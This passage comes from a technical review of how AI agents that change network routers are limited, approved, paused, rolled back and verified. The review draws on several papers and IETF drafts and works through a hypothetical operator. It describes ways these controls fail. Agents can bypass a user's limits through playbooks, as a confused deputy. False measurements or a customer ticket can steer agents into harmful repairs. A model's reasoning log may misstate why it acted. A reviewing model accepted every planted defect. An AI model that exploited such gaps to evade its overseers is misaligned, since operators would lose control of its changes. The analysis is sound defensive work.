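For the first three months, a central team managed the policies. Since then, each team that owns a tool has written that tool's policy in a file that others must review before it takes effect. The median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4.

The new arrangement may well have caused much of this improvement, since changes no longer had to wait for the central team. But the comparison is between early and later months of a new system, and people would probably have become faster at writing policies anyway. Malik and colleagues concede that their approach assumes every tool team knows enough about security to write a sound policy. Central rules that the teams can't override provide some protection if a team doesn't.

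An approved policy takes effect within 30 seconds, so an engineer can withdraw a permission quickly, but a mistaken policy takes effect just as fast. Cloudflare lost customer prefixes in February 2026 in a system that also applied changes immediately.

### Three tiers of approval

| Tier | Duration | Intended use | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard permissions | Indefinite | Reading and diagnosis | Read |
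| Temporary elevation | Up to 8 hours | Configuration changes | Act only through a playbook |
| Multi-party approval | One operation | Production writes | Cannot start the request |

These tiers are decision-authority levels because they set what an agent may do and who has to agree. But "configuration changes" and "production writes" overlap. R1 and R2 are live routers, so Changes A and C each fall into both categories. Malik and colleagues explain that the requirements rise with risk and that multi-party approval is for high-risk actions, but they give no criteria for assigning changes to tiers, so an operator would have to write its own.

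AS 64500 could reasonably put Change A in the temporary elevation tier. The agent concludes from the error counts that the transceiver is failing and requests that the engine start the playbook. The playbook sets the cost to 20 on both routers, checks every link that gains traffic, including the links to the providers, and then sets the cost to 100. If a link is close to its limit, the playbook restores the cost of 10.

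The Arrcus draft doesn't allow this sequence, because it forbids an agent from taking a step that depends on the result of an earlier one. Here engineers wrote and tested the steps in advance, including what happens if R1 accepts the new cost and R3 doesn't. The agent chooses the playbook and the link but can't change the steps while the playbook runs. The elevation could also be much shorter than eight hours, since the playbook needs only a few minutes.

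Change B doesn't fit the labels as neatly, because it isn't a configuration change. The operator could allow it through a playbook that first checks whether R2 is announcing 203.0.113.0/24 to AS 64497. If R2 isn't, the playbook stops, because the reset would take the whole network offline.

Change C probably belongs under multi-party approval, given how far a mistake can spread. The agent can explain to Ana why it recommends the edit, but she has to open the approval request herself, and at least one other person has to agree. Malik and colleagues don't let agents open these requests, however reliable they have been, because they don't want an unpredictable program to authorize its own high-risk actions. The rule also stops an agent from wearing engineers down with a stream of requests. If R2 were already leaking routes, though, finding two people would take time.

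The rule doesn't make the approvers independent of the agent. If the agent misreads the fault but writes a convincing explanation, that explanation may lead Ana to open the request and her colleague to approve it. They would be better protected if one of them looked at the measurements and the predicted announcements before reading the agent's recommendation.

### Permission to start a playbook

A playbook writes to the network with its own system identity, so it can bypass the limits on the compound identity. Suppose a trainee at AS 64500 may read router data, but neither the trainee nor the agent may change link costs. If the trainee asks the agent to fix a link, and the agent may start the cost playbook, the playbook can still change the link's cost.

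Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its permissions for someone who has fewer. Malik and colleagues write that an agent can never exceed the permissions of the person it acts for. This holds for the agent's direct requests, but they don't explain whether the engine also checks the playbook's changes against that person's permissions. AS 64500 could prevent this misuse by letting the agent start a playbook only for someone who is allowed to make the same change by hand.

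An operator may sometimes be right to let a trainee start a safe, well-tested repair without broader access to the router. The operator should then explicitly grant permission for that repair's playbook, so that the trainee doesn't acquire it merely by asking an agent.

The inputs a playbook accepts matter as much as who may start it. A playbook that removes a named prefix from a named filter gives the agent very little freedom. If the playbook instead accepts any filter text and installs it on any router, the agent has almost the same power as a write account, even though the access table still lists it as read-only.

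Operators could gradually give agents broader access. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes teams that start with a read-only agent, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and then grant more access than they intended. Refusing all direct writes prevents the usual form of this, but a team in a hurry could still widen an existing playbook's inputs instead of writing a new playbook. Reviewers should therefore treat a new input as a new permission.

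### Eight months without an unauthorized write

The system covered more than 20 agents, more than 60 playbooks, more than 30 tools and services, and 123 active human users.

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized writes | 0 |
| Detected attempts to gain extra privileges | 47, all blocked |
| Average time for an authorization check | 3.2 milliseconds |
| Time within which 99% of checks finished | 8.1 milliseconds |
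| Legitimate operations refused | 0.3% |

The agents had no write access to network devices, so zero unauthorized writes is the expected result if that restriction worked. The result is still useful, because a fault in the engine or a forgotten password could have defeated the restriction. But it is not evidence that agents would behave safely with write access, since they never had it.

An authorized change can also be wrong. Rogers' staff had permission to delete their filter in 2022, and Cloudflare's automation had permission to change the company's policies in Miami in January 2026. Both companies would therefore have recorded zero unauthorized writes on the days of their outages. The paper doesn't report how many playbook runs failed or how many made a fault worse.

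The 47 blocked attempts sound more like a test of the controls, but the number is small. If a fraction $p$ of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, the chance of blocking all 47 would be

$$(1-p)^{47}$$

This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.06. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result of the 47 attempts is therefore compatible with any true failure rate from zero to about 6%.

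The attempts may not have been independent, either. Agents often retry after a refusal, so a few mistakes could account for many of the 47. If there were only ten distinct attempts, the upper limit would be about 26%. Most of the attempts may also have been calls to hallucinated tools, which are probably easier to stop than a deliberate attack.

The count of 47 also leaves out any attempts that nobody detected. Malik and colleagues don't explain how they identified the 47. If they counted refusals in the engine's log, they would have found only attempts that the engine blocked, because an attempt that got through would look like ordinary activity. Outside testers could give a better estimate by making a known number of attempts and counting how many the system stopped.

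A check takes 3.2 milliseconds on average, while a repair takes minutes, so operators have little reason to skip checks to save time.

The engine mistakenly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. This figure is harder to interpret because somebody has to decide which requests were legitimate. If it is a percentage of the 450 operations the agents performed on an average day, the engine wrongly refused one or two a day. That seems tolerable for routine work but could matter more during an outage, when agents make unusual requests that the policy authors may not have foreseen.

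Refusals became less common over the eight months. Malik and colleagues attribute this to agents learning their limits "through reinforcement", but they don't describe any training. Engineers may also have improved the agents' instructions or loosened policies that were too strict.

### Do the activity counts agree?

The paper gives several usage figures that are hard to reconcile. Its abstract mentions thousands of operations a day by agents and playbooks together, while the results give 450 a day for the agents. The paper also reports 3,558 agent messages and 1,474 playbook runs in what it calls the measurement period.

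If that period was the full eight months (about 240 days), the agents performed roughly 108,000 operations, or about 30 per message. This is plausible if one message can lead an agent to query many devices.

The playbooks ran about six times a day. For the daily total to reach even 2,000, they would have had to perform the remaining 1,550 operations, or about 250 per run. A playbook that checks hundreds of devices could do this, but one that changes the cost of a single link would need only a few operations. The figures may still be consistent, since the measurement period may have been shorter and "operation" may have more than one meaning. Without the measurement period and a definition of "operation", the abstract's "thousands" is weak evidence of how heavily people used the system.

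Malik and colleagues also report that the agents resolved more than 1,400 tasks autonomously. That figure is close to the 1,474 playbook runs, which suggests that they counted each run as a resolved task. If so, the total includes any repair that ran to the end without fixing the fault.

### A companion paper in which an agent makes the repairs

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a cloud network repair system that is hard to reconcile with the access rules. The system has separate agents for receiving incidents, planning repairs, carrying them out and verifying the results. The execution agent obtains locks on devices, applies the repairs and adapts them to what it observes.

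The execution agent may work by starting playbooks, since Malik makes playbooks the main source of knowledge for planning and execution. The two accounts would then largely agree, although a playbook with fixed steps leaves little room to adapt. The papers could also describe different parts of the network or different stages of the work. An operator can't tell from the papers which explanation is right, and this matters because an agent that applies its own repairs needs write access.

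The papers also treat an agent's record differently. In the companion paper, an agent can rise from suggesting actions at Level 0 to acting without human involvement at Level 3, and at Level 4 it can refine its own procedures. Promotion depends on measures such as its success rate and how often people override it. In the access paper, an agent cannot start a multi-party approval, however successful its record.

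Promoting agents for past successes carries the risk that Rogers discovered when routine phases of an upgrade lowered the risk rating of an unusual phase. Malik's design reduces this risk by approving autonomous work for particular categories of incident and demoting an agent in any category where it fails too often. The categories would have to be narrow, because if "BGP faults" were a single category, an agent could earn the authority to edit export filters by successfully resetting twenty sessions.

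Malik reports that the system resolved more than 90% of incidents of well-understood types without human help, in minutes instead of hours. He doesn't give the number of incidents or list the types, so readers can infer little from the percentage about session resets or filter edits. He also reports that fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and that none of these repairs affected customers.

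### Choosing the wrong playbook

The access rules can't detect an unnecessary repair, because the agent has permission to make it. If the same rate applied to the 1,474 playbook runs in the access paper, up to 73 could have been unnecessary, though the two papers may count cases differently.

An attacker could cause such errors on purpose. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* that false measurements can mislead agents that run computer systems.

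Suppose AS 64500 has made a correct Change C, so the outside world can reach it only through the session between R1 and AS 64496. A false measurement then makes that session appear stuck. The agent opens an incident and asks to start the reset playbook. Ana is signed in, the agent may use the playbook, the neighbour is on the permitted list and the incident is open. The request passes all six checks, the playbook runs as designed, and AS 64500 goes offline until the session reopens.

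The restriction to playbooks still limits the damage. The agent can't delete R2's filter, because no playbook does that, and it can't reset a session that the policy doesn't list. To prevent the outage as well, the playbook has to check the agent's diagnosis before acting on it. It should query R1 directly to check whether the session is exchanging routes, and query R2 to check whether the operator's prefix has another path out. Reading this information from the shared store of measurements would be less safe, since the false measurement may be there too.

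Malik's companion paper includes checks of this kind. Before a repair, the system works out which customers the repair could affect, whether there is enough spare equipment, and whether other work in progress would add to the effect. These checks might still miss the danger in AS 64500. R2's connection to AS 64497 is up, so an equipment check would find a second path even though the operator no longer announces its addresses there. Change C is finished, so it wouldn't appear as work in progress. The check has to compare announced routes as well as working links.

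Malik also requires several model runs to agree on critical decisions. This can catch a random error in one run, but if all the runs receive the same false measurement, they may well agree on the wrong playbook.

Using several agents introduces another route for bad information. One agent might read a ticket in which a customer blames the session with AS 64496 and pass this on as a diagnosis. The repair agent never sees the ticket and has no reason to suspect that the diagnosis came from a customer. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their policies, which they write separately for each agent, don't fully address this problem. Passing on the original evidence with the diagnosis would at least let the playbook or an engineer check the diagnosis.

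Even the right procedure can fail if the people who wrote it misunderstood a command. In January 2023, a planned change to a router's IP address led to a Microsoft outage that affected Azure, Teams and Outlook. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage blamed on WAN router IP change* quotes the company's explanation that a command made the router send messages to every other router in its wide area network, and all of them began recomputing their connections. No AI agent appears in Microsoft's account. According to the post-mortem quoted in ITPro Today's *A Deep Dive into the Recent Microsoft Cloud Services Outage*, an engineer was adding capacity in Madrid, using steps to be repeated for each new router. A playbook containing the same command would also have run it.

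## Requirements for human approval, pausing and rollback

If a playbook or an agent passes every check and still begins to do harm, somebody has to stop it, find out how far it got and undo what they can. In two Internet-Drafts from July 2026, Wu and colleagues describe this problem, and Ma and colleagues list requirements for a solution called ICON (Intervention, Control, and Observability for Network Management Agents). The drafts share four authors, from Huawei, Cisco and Telefónica, and Wu and colleagues' draft also has one from China Mobile. Neither draft reports results from a working system.

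In the paper, "control" means the limits an operator sets before an agent acts, and "intervention" means an emergency action against an agent that has exceeded those limits or run into problems.

### What the drafts find missing

Wu and colleagues argue that identity and access management (IAM) was designed for people and for programs with fixed behaviour. An unusual fault can require more permissions than an agent's usual task, so they say operators end up granting broader access than most tasks need. This objection is weaker against newer credentials, such as the token that let AS 64500's agent make one change, and their draft lists narrow, short-lived credentials as current best practice. Their objection about delegation is stronger, because no consistent rule determines how much authority an agent receives when a trusted agent passes work to it.

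Guardrails, the automatic checks on a model's inputs and outputs, have two gaps that matter for routing. They typically check one step at a time, so they can miss a series of valid steps that together cause a failure, such as Change C followed by Change B. Many are also designed on the assumption that malicious instructions come from the user, but an agent can pick them up from a document or a tool's output.

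Operators today mostly stop an agent by killing its process or revoking its key. Killing the process saves no state to recover from and can't block one kind of action while allowing others. Some agent frameworks offer more options. LangGraph, for example, can pause an agent until a person answers, but the developer has to write the pause into the agent's code, and a system outside the framework can't trigger it.

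### The supervision system and the enforcement component

In the version of 6 July, Ma and colleagues separate the supervision system from the component that enforces its policies. Engineers use the supervision system to set rules and handle emergencies, and it turns their instructions into machine-readable policies. The enforcement component sits between that system and the agents, and could be part of a gateway or a wrapper around each agent. If Ana requires approval for filter edits, the enforcement component holds the agent's request for Change C until she answers.

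The 19 July version removes the separate component, and the environment the agent runs in enforces the policies instead. A few sentences still refer to the old component, so the authors may not have settled the design.

The earlier arrangement is safer for AS 64500. If one vendor's software both runs the agent and enforces its limits, as in the Arrcus draft, a fault or an intruder in that software can compromise both the agent and the enforcement, while a gateway the operator controls can still refuse the edit.

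Both versions let engineers give instructions in ordinary language, which software translates into commands. This is convenient for setting policy but risky in an emergency. "Stop the filter change on R2" could mean pausing the agent, cancelling the edit or reversing it. The emergency stop should therefore be a button with one fixed meaning.

### Limits on settings, times and data

Ma and colleagues want operators to limit an agent to particular parts of the network, devices, protocols and tools. Within a router, the limits should cover individual settings, operations and datastores (separate copies of the configuration).

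Limiting the agent to certain datastores would allow a simple form of approval. The agent could prepare Change C in the candidate configuration, the working copy, and Ana could commit it. NACM, the standard access rules for routers, can't express this limit directly because it applies the same rules to every datastore. The operator can get close by denying the agent the `commit` operation, as long as the router doesn't also accept direct edits to the live configuration. Ana would have to read the whole working copy before committing it, because it might also contain a colleague's unfinished edits.

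The agent must also keep to authorized maintenance windows. Starting inside the window isn't enough, because the agent needs time to watch the result and perhaps undo the change. If the window closes at $t_{\text{end}}$, the latest sensible start is

$$t_{\text{start}} = t_{\text{end}} - (d_{\text{change}} + d_{\text{watch}} + d_{\text{undo}})$$

where each $d$ is the time that one stage takes. If Change C takes 2 minutes to make, 30 to watch and 5 to undo, an agent whose window closes at 04:00 has to start by 03:23. Read strictly, the requirement would also prevent an agent from repairing a route leak at two in the afternoon. The draft doesn't mention an exception for emergencies, so the operator would have to add one.

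The agent must check that its data is fresh and intact. The draft sets no maximum age, which is reasonable because some data goes out of date much faster than the rest. R2's export filter may stay the same for months, but the session between R1 and AS 64496 can fail in a second. If R1 reports its session states every five minutes, an agent relying on those reports could withdraw the operator's prefix from AS 64497 several minutes after the only other route has failed. Before Change C, the agent should query R1 directly for the session's current state.

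The agent must also verify that the configuration it wrote matches the operator's intent. An agent that misunderstood the intent will probably repeat the error when it checks its own work, so this safeguard is weak unless another program does the checking.

### From read-write to read-only

An operator should be able to tighten these limits while the agent is working. If R1's session fails while Change C is waiting for approval, the supervision system could reduce the agent to read-only access. The agent could continue its diagnosis but couldn't withdraw the last route to the network.

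Suppose the system makes the agent read-only after the agent has raised the link cost on R1 but before it has done so on R3. The agent can then neither finish Change A nor undo it. Another program with write access, such as the gateway, would have to restore the old cost. Before using this control, the operator therefore needs to decide who completes or reverses unfinished work.

Someone also has to choose the trigger for disabling the agent. An engineer could disable it by hand, or the system could do so in response to a measurement, such as a sudden drop in the number of routes. An automatic trigger is faster, but a false measurement could disable the agent just when the operator needs it to make a repair.

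### What Ana can change before she approves Change C

Suppose the connection to AS 64497 is dropping packets and the agent proposes Change C. The operator requires approval for filter edits, so the enforcement component holds the edit and sends Ana a request. If she doesn't answer, the request should go to the next person on a list. With three people and five minutes for each, the agent could wait 15 minutes. The draft doesn't specify what happens if the last person doesn't answer.

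Ma and colleagues want engineers to see the agent's reasoning, the alarms and measurements behind it, its confidence, and the difference between the old and new configurations. They don't ask for a prediction of what the change will do. Ana needs to see which routes R2 will announce afterwards and where the incoming traffic will go. Suppose R1's connection to AS 64496 can carry 5 gigabits per second and already receives 3, while R2's connection receives 2.5. Change C would send all 5.5 to R1, more than its connection can carry, and the one-line edit doesn't show this.

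Ana can approve the change, reject it or modify it. She can also correct the agent by clarifying the goal, adding a constraint or supplying information it lacked. Here she might tell it about the limit on R1's connection and let it try again.

She might instead rewrite the change herself so that R2 keeps announcing the prefix to AS 64497 but repeats the operator's AS number several times in the path, which makes the route look longer. Some networks would then switch to the other provider, and R2 would remain available as a backup. AS 64497 itself would probably still prefer its customer's direct route, so this would move less traffic than Change C.

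Any checks on the agent's version don't apply to Ana's, because hers is a different edit. The gateway should run the checks again and create a new approval record before her edit reaches R2. The draft allows engineers to modify pending changes but doesn't mention repeating the checks. Without that step, a tired engineer could introduce a mistake at the one point where no check would catch it.

### What Ana can reverse after the neighbours have reacted

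Once R2 has withdrawn the prefix, Ana can put the entry back in the filter. R2 then announces the prefix again, and other networks return to the old path as they receive the announcement. Some networks temporarily ignore a prefix that keeps disappearing and returning. An agent that made and reversed Change C several times could therefore leave parts of the internet without that path after the last reversal.

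A faulty version is harder to clean up. If someone had deleted the whole filter and R2 had leaked routes, restoring the filter would make R2 withdraw them. But AS 64497's router might already have closed the session because R2 had announced too many prefixes. If AS 64497's engineers have to reset the session themselves, Ana can't reopen it and has to telephone them. No rollback command at AS 64500 can change another company's router, so the approval request should include that company's contact details.

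### Pausing and stopping an agent

An agent can also request human help during a task. When it encounters an ambiguous situation, conflicting policies or a decision in which its confidence is too low, the system suspends the task and passes it to a person. The handover must preserve the agent's context and the record of its reasoning so that the engineer doesn't have to restart the diagnosis.

The supervisor must also be able to pause the agent. Suppose the agent has applied Change C with a confirmed commit, and Ana pauses it 30 seconds later. The agent never sends the second commit, so R2 restores the old filter when the timer runs out. However, the agent's saved state still records the prefix as withdrawn. If Ana resumes the agent an hour later, it may act on that outdated record. The agent should read the routers again after every pause, and it will need a new approval if the old one has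 expired.

A pause can also leave a change half done, as with the two link costs in Change A. Ma and colleagues require the supervisor to be able to stop an agent immediately, so the software can't always wait for a convenient point. Ana should at least see which steps are complete before she decides what to do next.

A hard stop ends the agent's work, with or without an immediate rollback. An operator would normally want the rollback for a route leak, but might skip it if the routers were already having trouble recomputing their paths or if she suspected that the agent had saved the wrong configuration.

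The stop has to work even if the model is stuck in a loop or no longer responds. Ma and colleagues call this an "out-of-band" signal but don't specify whether it needs its own network connection. A separate connection matters if the agent runs in a cloud data centre and its change has cut AS 64500 off from the internet. Ana can't send a stop signal to the agent over the failed connection, but she can use the management network to remove its write access on R2, so the agent can't make another edit there when the connection returns.

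The first version of the draft also required agents to send regular signals that they were running, and let the operator define what happens after a timeout. The second version drops this requirement. It was worth keeping, because a frozen agent can look the same as an idle one from outside.

### Three scopes of rollback

Rollback can cover a few steps, a whole task or a series of related tasks. Suppose customers complain of packet loss, and the agent responds with Changes A, B and C in turn, each as a separate task in the same conversation. It makes Change A in two steps, raising the link cost from 10 to 20 as a trial and then to 100.

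| Scope | What the supervisor reverses | In the example | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Selected steps, while the task continues | Only the second step of Change A, so the link cost returns from 100 to the trial value of 20 on both routers | Any packets already lost to congestion |
| Task | Everything one task has changed | R2's filter gets its entry back | Other networks need time to return to the old path |
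| Context | Everything changed by the related tasks | Both link costs return to 10 and R2's filter gets its entry back | The disruption from resetting the session |

The smallest rollback scope is useful when most of the work is sound. In Ma and colleagues' example, an agent installs a new device, and the supervisor can reverse a failed script while keeping the software image the agent has already downloaded. On a router, though, the steps may depend on one another. Reversing the cost change on R3 alone would send traffic in one direction back over the failing link.

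The broadest rollback scope suits an investigation that was wrong from the start. If the packet loss came from a customer's own equipment, Ana could undo all the configuration changes at once. But if the transceiver between R1 and R3 was failing, the same command would also undo a good repair. Engineers at AS 64500 should start a new conversation for each incident, because one context could cover several unrelated repairs if they keep the same conversation open for a week.

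The draft doesn't specify whether rollback means restoring a saved copy or reversing the agent's individual edits. If another engineer adds a new customer's prefix to R2's filter after Change C, restoring the old copy would remove that prefix, while reversing only the agent's edit would keep it. Reversing the edit is safer here, but it can fail if someone has since changed the same entry.

### How many approvals can an engineer judge well?

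Wu and colleagues argue that human review doesn't scale when agents work at high speed or in large numbers, but they cite no measurements of how well engineers review changes. Nispel mentions unidentified research in which 57% of IT leaders expected to take people out of the loop within a year. That figure describes their plans and isn't evidence about whether approvals catch mistakes.

The time spent on approvals depends heavily on which actions need them. Microsoft's network agents performed about 450 operations a day, and approving each one would take 15 hours at two minutes each. Most of these operations were probably harmless reads, so most of that time would be wasted. Approving only the estimated six playbook runs a day would take an hour, even at ten minutes each.

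The quality of the approvals is harder to estimate. Suppose an operator sorts its changes into routine ones, which it could approve as a class, and all the others. Let $h_1$ be the harm it expects from the routine changes after automatic checks, and $h_2$ the harm from the others. Engineers prevent a share $c_{\text{all}}$ of the harm when they review everything, and a share $c_{\text{few}}$ of $h_2$ when they review only the others. Approving the routine changes as a class then causes less harm overall if

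$$(c_{\text{few}} - c_{\text{all}})\,h_2 > c_{\text{all}}\,h_1$$

The left side is the benefit of closer attention to the other changes, and the right side is the protection the operator gives up on the routine ones. If the larger workload cuts the engineers' success rate from 80% to 50%, class approval is better whenever $h_2$ is more than about 1.7 times $h_1$. If it cuts the rate only to 75%, $h_2$ has to be more than 15 times $h_1$. These percentages are made up for illustration, and the right choice depends on the operator's actual rates.

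An operator can measure how often its engineers refuse faulty requests by adding deliberately faulty ones to the approval queue and making sure they can't reach a router. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If engineers refuse 24 of 30, their true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. The operator would have to repeat the test at different workloads to find out how much attention falls as workload rises.

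### Approving every change or approving a class

The case for individual approval is strongest for changes whose effect depends on the state of the network. An engineer who knows about Change C would refuse Change B that evening, although she might have allowed it the day before. Individual approval also suits a small operator. AS 64500 may have only a few repairs a week, so its engineers are unlikely to become careless from reviewing too many requests.

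Advance approval lets people study a type of change once, during the day, with a laboratory test and no outage in progress. Software then checks the agreed conditions every time, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Reviewing each change individually offers less protection than it appears to if the engineer has only a minute and sees only the edited line. Several people reviewed Cloudflare's faulty plan in Newark without noticing the missing filter.

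Advance approval covers every change in a class, even though their risks can differ. Wu and colleagues describe trust scores that rise while an agent follows its policies and fall quickly when it breaks them. The agent's access depends on its score. An operator would need a separate score for each type of change to avoid repeating the error in Rogers' risk ratings.

It seems best to use different approval rules for the three sample changes. The operator can approve Change A in advance for one link and a fixed range of costs, subject to a load check. It could also approve Change B in advance if software first confirms that the other provider is receiving the operator's prefix. An engineer should approve Change C each time, because it is rare and a mistake can spread to other companies' networks.

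Wu and colleagues also suggest a way to reduce approval requests while keeping people in the process. At a "quality gate" between stages, the engineer receives the complete plan, a complete risk assessment and one specific decision to make. Ana would judge a whole repair instead of approving each command. The agent would still need to notify her if conditions changed during the repair.

### Can an agent's reasoning and confidence serve as evidence?

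Both drafts require records of why an agent acted as well as what it did, including its chain of reasoning, the evidence it used and its confidence scores. The second version of the requirements adds audit logs that nobody can alter.

Some of this evidence is reliable. The program around the model can record which alarm started the work, what data the agent read, which tools it called and what R2's filter contained before and after. An investigator can compare these entries with the routers' own logs.

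The reasoning differs from the other records because the model writes it, and it may not describe what actually led to the action. It can still help an investigator. If it shows that the agent took "remove the export filter" from a customer's ticket, the investigator can check whether that ticket exists. But a sensible explanation for Change C doesn't establish that the agent had a sensible reason for making it, and protecting the log from alteration doesn't make the explanation accurate.

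An operator needs to test an agent's confidence scores separately. If an agent gives 200 diagnoses a confidence of 90%, about 180 should turn out to be right. If only 150 are, a score of 90% corresponds to 75% accuracy, and the operator has to change the threshold for calling an engineer. The operator needs separate results for each type of fault, since an agent may be well calibrated on link errors but badly calibrated on filters. For rare faults, the operator may never have enough cases to test the score. Ma and colleagues don't define how an agent should calculate the score or how an operator should test it.

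Even an accurate confidence score may measure only the agent's diagnosis, not whether its proposed change is safe. The agent could be right to be 99% confident that the connection to AS 64497 is dropping packets, and still propose a change that overloads R1. False measurements could also make it confident about a fault that doesn't exist. An operator can reasonably require an additional approval when confidence is low, but shouldn't waive an approval because confidence is high.

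### Is a new protocol necessary?

Wu and colleagues promise to explain why a new protocol is the best solution, but in the same draft they defer choosing a protocol until people agree on the requirements. They want to build on existing IETF protocols where possible. Ma and colleagues also leave the choice open. Existing tools already cover a good part of what they ask for.

| Function | Existing mechanism | What is still missing |
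|---|---|---|
| Limiting an agent to certain settings | NACM | Separate limits for each datastore |
| Asking an engineer to approve | CIBA and OAuth tokens | A common format for routing changes, and approvals in the middle of a task |
| Recording the agent's work | OpenTelemetry, a standard for collecting logs and traces from software | A way to mark a step as waiting for approval |
| Pausing and resuming | Features of particular agent frameworks | A command that works on any vendor's agent |
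| Undoing a change | Confirmed commit on each router | Coordinated rollback across routers and tasks |

AS 64500 could manage without a new protocol if it had one agent and one gateway. The gateway could hold the agent's requests during a pause and refuse them after a stop. The case for a new protocol is stronger for a large operator with agents from several vendors, because its engineers would otherwise need a different procedure for each product during an outage. Even then, a few standard messages for pausing, resuming, stopping and modifying a pending change might be enough.

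A separate IETF proposal for communication between agents met similar doubts. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) cover a meeting on 23 July about whether to form a working group. Richard Barnes suggested that the proposed session layer looked like a problem for applications, noting that established protocols such as HTTP and SSH don't support pausing and resuming. Brian Trammell asked for the smallest set of functions that would make the new uses work. Pamela Dingle said that starting a session is easy but revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available.

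In a non-binding show of hands, 154 participants favoured forming a group and 51 opposed it. The initial scope was right according to 38 participants, while 124 disagreed. There were 137 willing to write or review drafts, but only 42 willing to implement the protocols. The minutes are a draft with provisional speaker names, and the proposal wasn't specifically about network operations. The counts still suggest that there is more interest in standards for agents than agreement on what to build.

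The IETF had not adopted either ICON draft as of late August 2026, according to its records for Ma and colleagues and for Wu and colleagues. The drafts' file names indicate that they are meant for the IETF's operations and management group, but neither is on the agenda that the IETF (2026) published for the group's session on 20 July. The next IETF meeting is in November 2026. The problem statement will expire on 7 January 2027 and the requirements draft on 20 January unless their authors renew them.

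## Experiments on checking an agent's routing changes

Most of these schemes let an agent change a router only if a check can catch a bad result. An operator can check a change beforehand, by predicting its effect, or afterwards, by measuring what the routers did. Researchers tested both approaches in 2025 and 2026, mostly on laboratory networks.

### Why an accepted command is weak evidence

When the repair agent raises the cost of the link on R1 to 100, R1's acceptance of the command confirms only that the setting is valid and that R1 has stored it. R3 needs the same setting at its end, and both routers have to move their traffic to the detour. An agent that can read only R1 can't confirm what R3 has done.

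Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) tested EvidenceNet, a system for checking agents' routing changes, in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* Each agent has an authority scope, the set of routers it may read and change. Narrow scopes limit the damage one agent can do, but they also prevent any agent from observing the whole network.

EvidenceNet therefore doesn't let agents declare their own work finished. A contract lists the observations that would prove success, and conventional software collects them from the routers. For Change A, the list could include R1's route to R3, R3's route to R1, and the cost at each end of the link. EvidenceNet accepts the work only if

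$$\text{complete} \wedge \text{consistent} \wedge \text{endorsed} \wedge \bigwedge_{o}\,(\text{source}_o \wedge \text{fresh}_o \wedge \text{correct}_o \wedge \text{supported}_o)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and the large one applies the conditions in brackets to every observation $o$.

| Condition | Meaning for Change A |
|---|---|
| Complete | EvidenceNet has a record of every observation on the list |
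| Consistent | The two ends of the link have the same cost |
| Source | R3's route comes from R3, in reply to the right command |
| Fresh | Nobody has changed a configuration through EvidenceNet since the observation |
| Correct | Both routes go through R2 |
| Supported and endorsed | A language model agrees with each observation and with the overall result |

The Arrcus draft also requires new measurements after a change, but an agent on R1 would take them only from R1.

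### Forty-five attempts on a live test network

Zhang and colleagues ran real routing software, FRRouting, on small emulated networks, with one GPT-5.4 mini agent per router. In the first experiment, the agents attempted each of three tasks 15 times: connecting routers through OSPF, passing a BGP route across the network, and filtering BGP routes.

The researchers replayed each attempt's commands on fresh copies of the network. A separate program, which the agents couldn't access, tested whether the network met all the requirements. The experiment compared EvidenceNet with a method that judged success from the commands and the routers' replies.

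| Task | Attempts | Successful | Accepted from commands and replies | Accepted by EvidenceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSPF connection | 15 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| BGP route propagation | 15 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| BGP filtering | 15 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Thirteen of the 45 attempts failed, so an operator that treated every finished attempt as a success would have been wrong 29% of the time. The method based on commands and replies wrongly rejected all 32 successes. EvidenceNet made the right decision on all 45 attempts.

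This result is good evidence for observing the network after a change, but 13 failures are too few to give a precise error rate. Even if the 13 were independent, the result is compatible with EvidenceNet wrongly accepting up to about 21% of failed attempts.

### How evidence goes stale

A router's report can be accurate when sent and wrong a minute later, so an agent should recheck R1's session just before Change C. EvidenceNet keeps a counter that rises by one after each successful configuration command, and it rejects any observation from before the latest rise. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took three successful attempts and altered the evidence, using observations from the wrong router, substitutes for the right record, or observations from before a fault. A method that considered only the content of the evidence accepted all 27 altered cases. EvidenceNet rejected all 27 and accepted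 all nine cases with sound evidence.

The counter doesn't rise if a cable fails or an engineer logs in to R1 directly, so an old observation can still pass as fresh. EvidenceNet collects observations one after another, and the network may change between the first and the last. Zhang and colleagues also assume that routers report their state accurately, so the tests don't cover an attacker who controls a router.

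### A second model did not catch the defects

The language model that reviews the evidence is meant to catch problems that the fixed rules miss. Zhang and colleagues planted one visible defect in each of 24 sets of evidence. In some, a later observation contradicted an earlier one, and in others, a monitoring summary was presented as a router's own output.

GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each reviewed every set three times, and both accepted all 24. A simple rule-based program rejected all 24, though the researchers had written it to catch these defects. A more capable model might have caught some of them. Still, an operator shouldn't count a second model's agreement as an approval without first testing that model on evidence it should reject.

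### How the evidence guided repairs

If EvidenceNet rejects the result, it can allow one round of repair. A coordinating agent receives the failed observations and the original task, then divides the repair among the agents responsible for the affected routers. For example, if R3's route to R1 still used the direct link after Change A, the agents would know to check the cost on R3. After the repair, EvidenceNet collects every observation again.

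Zhang and colleagues introduced three faults, each on one router: a wrong AS number for a BGP neighbour, a wrongly attached route filter, and a wrong OSPF network type. They tested each fault three times with repair and three times without. The network recovered in all nine trials with repair and in none of the nine without it.

The comparison doesn't show how much the evidence helped, because in the runs without repair nobody tried to fix the fault. A better comparison would give a second group of agents the same chance to repair the network without showing them the failed observations.

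Every repair also sent commands to three routers, although only one had a fault. Some of these commands may only have repeated existing settings. But on AS 64500's network, a repair to R2's filter that also sent commands to R1 could put both provider connections at risk. The prototype has no rollback, so the operator would have to use confirmed commits and limit each repair to named routers and settings.

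### How often models repair a configuration correctly

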